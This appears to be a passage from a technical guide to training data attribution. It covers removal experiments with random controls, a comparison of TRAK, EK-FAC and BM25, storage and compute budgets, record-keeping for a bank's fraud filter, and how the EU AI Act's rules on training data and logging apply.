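The check that takes the most compute is to remove the top-ranked data, retrain and compare the result with a random-removal control. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which examines how language models learn grammar, describes an especially careful control that matches each of 60,000 influential sentences with a random sentence of the same length and similar word frequency. A second control consists of 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25.

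The size of a removal's effect matters, as well as whether it can be distinguished from the control. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports the two separately for image generators, because a removal can differ reliably from the control while barely changing the images. Random removal alone reduced the similarity between the original and regenerated images by about 2% to 3%.

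Removing data can also give results that contradict a test that looks for known documents. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues chose 50 facts stated in 11,522 of about 1.56 million training examples. They removed 11,522 examples chosen in different ways and retrained a language model each time. The table shows drops relative to models retrained with nothing removed, which correctly answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions about these facts.

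| Examples removed | Average share of each fact's stating examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, usual score | 13% | 8 points |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 points |
| EK-FAC, usual score | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 points |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 points |
| All examples stating the facts | 100% | 9 points |

BM25 was by far the best at finding examples that state the facts, but removing the examples EK-FAC selected did three times as much damage as removing BM25's. The model could evidently learn most of the answers from other text. EK-FAC's selection also included examples that teach a general pattern, such as what kind of answer a type of question needs, and removing the selection lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 14 points. Accuracy on unrelated types of fact changed by at most 4 points, so the models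 had not become worse at everything.

BM25 would therefore be better for finding a source to cite, and EK-FAC for changing what the model learns. A method with a high linear datamodeling score could still fail at either task, because the score measures how accurate its predictions are for random subsets of the training data, which usually keep some copies of a repeated fact.

### Symptoms and likely causes

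A trace can look suspicious and still be correct. Lineage that includes half the data set may be accurate, especially after an average or many training steps. The analyst then needs scores or removals instead. Rankings that change between seeds may also be accurate, if each run relied on different copies of the same information.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Replay gives a different training row | missing step, setting or library version | replay one step at a time and find the first mismatch |
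| Lineage names half the data set | averages, imputation, a custom function that the tracker cannot inspect, or repeated training steps | find the step where the list grows, then change listed rows and see whether its output changes |
| The same rows rank top for every query | outliers with large gradients, or a weight that favours poorly learned rows | count the distinct rows across many queries, then rescale the scores or drop the weight |
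| Top rows are unusually short | averaging over tokens, or scaling gradients to equal length | add up token scores, or compare rows of similar length |
| Top rows share a format but not a subject | gradients that reflect the form of the answer | put the same questions in another format and trace again |
| Rankings change with the seed | training noise, data order or interchangeable rows | measure the overlap between runs, then add up scores by source |
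| Removing the top rows changes nothing | remaining copies or paraphrases, wrong scores, or an effect smaller than the noise | remove larger groups, search for paraphrases and add seeds, with a random-removal control each time |
| Planted rows rank low | a failed method, or planted rows that had no effect | retrain without the planted rows and see whether the behaviour disappears |

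## What access, records, storage and computing the methods need

The bank's analyst can replay a trace only if someone kept the raw rows and the settings. Every method depends on records like these, and some of these records exist only if the developer saves them during the original training run. The number of training runs in the table includes the original run.

| Method | Data | Data order | Seeds | Checkpoints with optimizer state | Storage | Training runs |
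|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation lineage | raw files and preparation code | not needed | only for random steps, such as sampling | none | links between rows, and copies of some tables | none |
| Annotated training (PrIU) | the rows to delete | the rows in each batch | starting weights | none | sums for every batch | one, then a cheaper replay per deletion |
| Exact removal | whole training set | needed to pair runs | needed to pair runs | optional, to skip early steps | small without checkpoints | seeds × (removals + 1) |
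| Subset sampling | whole training set | not needed | useful for recreating the subsets | none | the rows in each subset and each model's outputs | hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| Gradient scores | whole training set, or gradients saved during training | only for methods that follow the training path | only for methods that follow the training path | needed for MAGIC; TracIn needs only the weights | 2 KB or more per example | usually one, plus a pass over the data |

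### What an outsider can do

An outsider who can only query a company's model can compare its answers to different prompts and, if the service reports probabilities, measure its loss on a text. They cannot compute gradients or remove training data. They could train a small model on data they suspect the company used, but this would show only that such data can produce a behaviour, not that it did so in the company's model.

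Someone with the finished weights can also compute gradients for any text they have, and so score their own documents as if the model had trained on them. But the formula produces a score for any text, so a high score is not evidence that a document was in the training data. To rank the real training examples, they would need those examples.

If the training data is open too, an outsider can search it, run most gradient methods and retrain small models without chosen documents. An exact counterfactual for the published model also requires its data order, seeds and software versions. Published checkpoints, such as OLMo 2's, let an outsider repeat part of the training instead of all of it. But open data may include only the cleaned text, and an outsider cannot trace that text back further without the raw files and the cleaning code.

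### Storage budgets

Links between input and output rows take little space. A join needs three numbers per output row, so recording a join that produces a billion rows takes 12 GB at four bytes per number. Recording imputation can take much more space, because the TensProv system of Belhajjame and colleagues saves a copy of the whole table as it was before imputation. Each copy of a table with a billion rows and 100 four-byte columns takes 400 GB.

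For annotated training, suppose a regression has 1,000 parameters and trains for 10,000 steps. At a million entries per step, PrIU's uncompressed tables would take 40 GB. Compressing each to its 50 strongest patterns (rank 50) leaves two tables of 1,000 by 50:

2 × 1,000 × 50 × 10,000 = 1 billion numbers, or 4 GB

This total depends on the number of parameters, not the number of training rows. The same formula gives 4 million GB for a billion parameters, so storage alone would rule the method out for large networks.

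Gradient scores need a record for every example. Traceprop's least demanding setting saves 512 numbers per example from the last block of layers and does not correct for curvature. Each record takes 2 KB, so a billion examples take 2 TB. Traceprop's main test on Pythia-1B tracked 34 modules. With an 8-by-8 table for each module, an example takes 2,176 numbers, and a billion examples take about 9 TB. Records the size of LoGRA's most accurate ones for GPT-2 would take about 2,600 TB for a billion examples.

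Shorter records are also less accurate. *Traceprop* gives a bound on the error that its simpler kind of random projection adds to the dot product of two gradients of length 1. The true dot product lies between −1 and 1. With 4,096 numbers (16 KB) per example, the error is very unlikely to exceed about 0.21 for any pair among 100,000 examples. With 512 numbers, the bound gives no useful guarantee, but it covers the worst case over billions of pairs, and a typical error is only about 0.04.

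The size of a checkpoint depends on the size of the model, not the size of the training data. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter, so a checkpoint stores three numbers per parameter, or 12 GB for a billion parameters at four bytes per number.

### Computing budgets

Exact removal needs little storage but many training runs. Testing 50 items with 50 seeds takes 2,550 runs, because each seed needs one original run and one run for each of the 50 removals. Training a separate original for each removal would take 5,000 runs. If a run takes 20 minutes, 2,550 runs take 35 days on one graphics processor. Detecting effects half as large would take four times as many seeds, or 10,200 runs.

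Subset sampling also uses its computing power for training. Its records are small because one bit is enough to record whether a subset includes a given row, so the records for 300,000 subsets of a 50,000-row data set take about 1.9 GB.

Gradient scores can also require more computation than one training run. If a language model was trained on its data in a single pass, a separate pass to collect the gradients takes roughly as much computation as the training did. Recording the gradients during training avoids the extra pass, but the recording must be turned on before training starts.

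### What to save before it is too late

Before training, the bank should save:

- a fixed copy of each raw file, with an identifier for every row
- each table as it stood before imputation, scaling or any other step that uses the whole table
- the starting weights and the state of every random-number generator
- the versions of the software and the type of hardware

The training run should save the order of the examples, the learning rate at each step and some checkpoints with the optimizer's state. A seed alone may not be enough to recover the order, because a later version of a library may produce a different shuffle from the same seed. Storing the order takes only 4 GB per pass over a billion examples.

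TensProv is meant for people who are still developing a pipeline and keeps its record in memory, so the bank would have to write the record to disk. A tool that compresses gradients with a random projection must keep that projection, because it has to apply the same one to the gradient of any later prediction. Traceprop can hold its compressed gradients on the graphics processor until the run ends, so a crash before then could lose them all.

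The bank may also need to choose its test examples in advance. In-Run Data Shapley, a method that *Traceprop* discusses, adds up each training example's contribution during a single training run, but only for test examples chosen before the run starts. To study other test examples later, the bank would have to replay training from saved checkpoints. Stored gradients let the bank choose test examples after training, which matters because it cannot know in advance which fraud it will miss.

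### Records of files, code and models

Many teams already use MLflow to log the settings and results of their experiments, and Git to track versions of their code. MLflow2PROV combines the two histories into a graph in the standard W3C PROV format. This artifact-level graph tracks whole files, code versions and models, and can show which versions of the data set and code produced a model. According to Ecosyste.ms' *mlflow2prov*, an index entry that reproduces the tool's documentation, the tool can merge the graphs of several projects. It can also include deleted model versions, but only after the user patches MLflow.

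*Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2020) recorded the development of a model that identifies geological structures in seismic images. From a trained model, a user could look up the oil field its training images came from, the noise filter's threshold and the size of the image tiles. Recording added less than 1% to the running time on a cluster with 946 graphics processors.

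If the fraud filter misses a fraudulent payment, an artifact-level record could lead the analyst to a particular month's purchase log but not to a row in it. The record also has no scores for how much the log mattered. The bank can use the record to retrain without that log, as long as the bank still has the data and not just its version number.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has separate rules for training data and for logs of a system in use. Article 10 contains most of the rules on training data for high-risk systems. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers (the organizations that develop these systems) to manage the data with suitable practices. These practices cover "the origin of data", the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and preparation steps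 such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation. Annex IV, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the technical documentation to describe the data's provenance and how the provider obtained and selected it. Article 10 does not require influence scores or a trace for each prediction.

The logging rules cover events after training. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial services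 law requires.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III covers credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's fraud filter would probably be exempt.

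Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Providers must publish a summary of the training content, which covers sources such as public data sets, private data sets, scraped web pages and user data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An outsider could learn from the summary what kinds of sources a company used, but could not use it to trace a prediction to a document.

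Regulators can get more access than the public. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, order access to the systems it supervises and require companies to keep relevant data and documents. However, these powers cannot recover the sequence in which a model was trained on its data if nobody saved it.

### Does Traceprop's export meet Article 26?

Article 26 does not list any "audit fields", although *Traceprop* presents its compliance report as matching them. The article's record-keeping paragraph covers logs that a system generates automatically, whereas the report lists source files, row numbers, preparation steps and influence scores. The report's published fields do not include the time of a prediction, the input or the person who reviewed the result. A deployer that kept only this report would therefore not meet the duty to keep logs.

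There is a better case for linking the report to Article 12. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, connects that article's rule on identifying risks with the ability to identify the data sets behind a model. If a log showed a harmful decision, Traceprop's report could help find the cause, but the bank would still need the log. The report fits Article 10 and Annex IV more closely, and those duties fall on the provider.

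The report also includes an erasure record that cites the EU's data protection law. The unlearning method behind the record is only approximate, and *Traceprop* recommends adding a method such as SISA where the duty to erase data is strict.

### Choosing a method

1. Decide whether the question is about use or effect. For a deletion request or an audit of where data came from, preparation lineage is enough to find the affected rows, and it needs no training runs.
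2. If the question is about effect, check whether the model allows a cheap update. For a ridge regression or a naive Bayes classifier, subtract the row's contribution from the stored sums or counts. For a regression trained by gradient descent, use PrIU if the original run saved its sums.
3. For other models, divide the computing budget by the cost of one training run.
4. With fewer than about ten runs, rank the data with gradient scores and treat the ranking as a list of suspects. If only one or two predictions matter and training is smooth enough, use MAGIC, which takes three to five runs' worth of computation for each.
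5. With tens or hundreds of runs, remove the suspected groups and retrain, using paired seeds and random-removal controls.
6. With thousands of runs, consider subset sampling, especially if there are many predictions to explain or the data contains many near-copies.
7. If even one full run is too expensive, restart from a late checkpoint or test smaller models of several sizes.

Suppose one training run of the bank's network takes 20 minutes and the bank has one graphics processor for a week, which is enough for 504 runs. With 25 seeds, testing the purchased file takes 75 runs: 25 on all the data, 25 without the file and 25 without the same number of random rows. Each further file adds 50 runs, so the bank can test nine files in total. If it has 40 files, it can use gradient scores to choose which nine to test.
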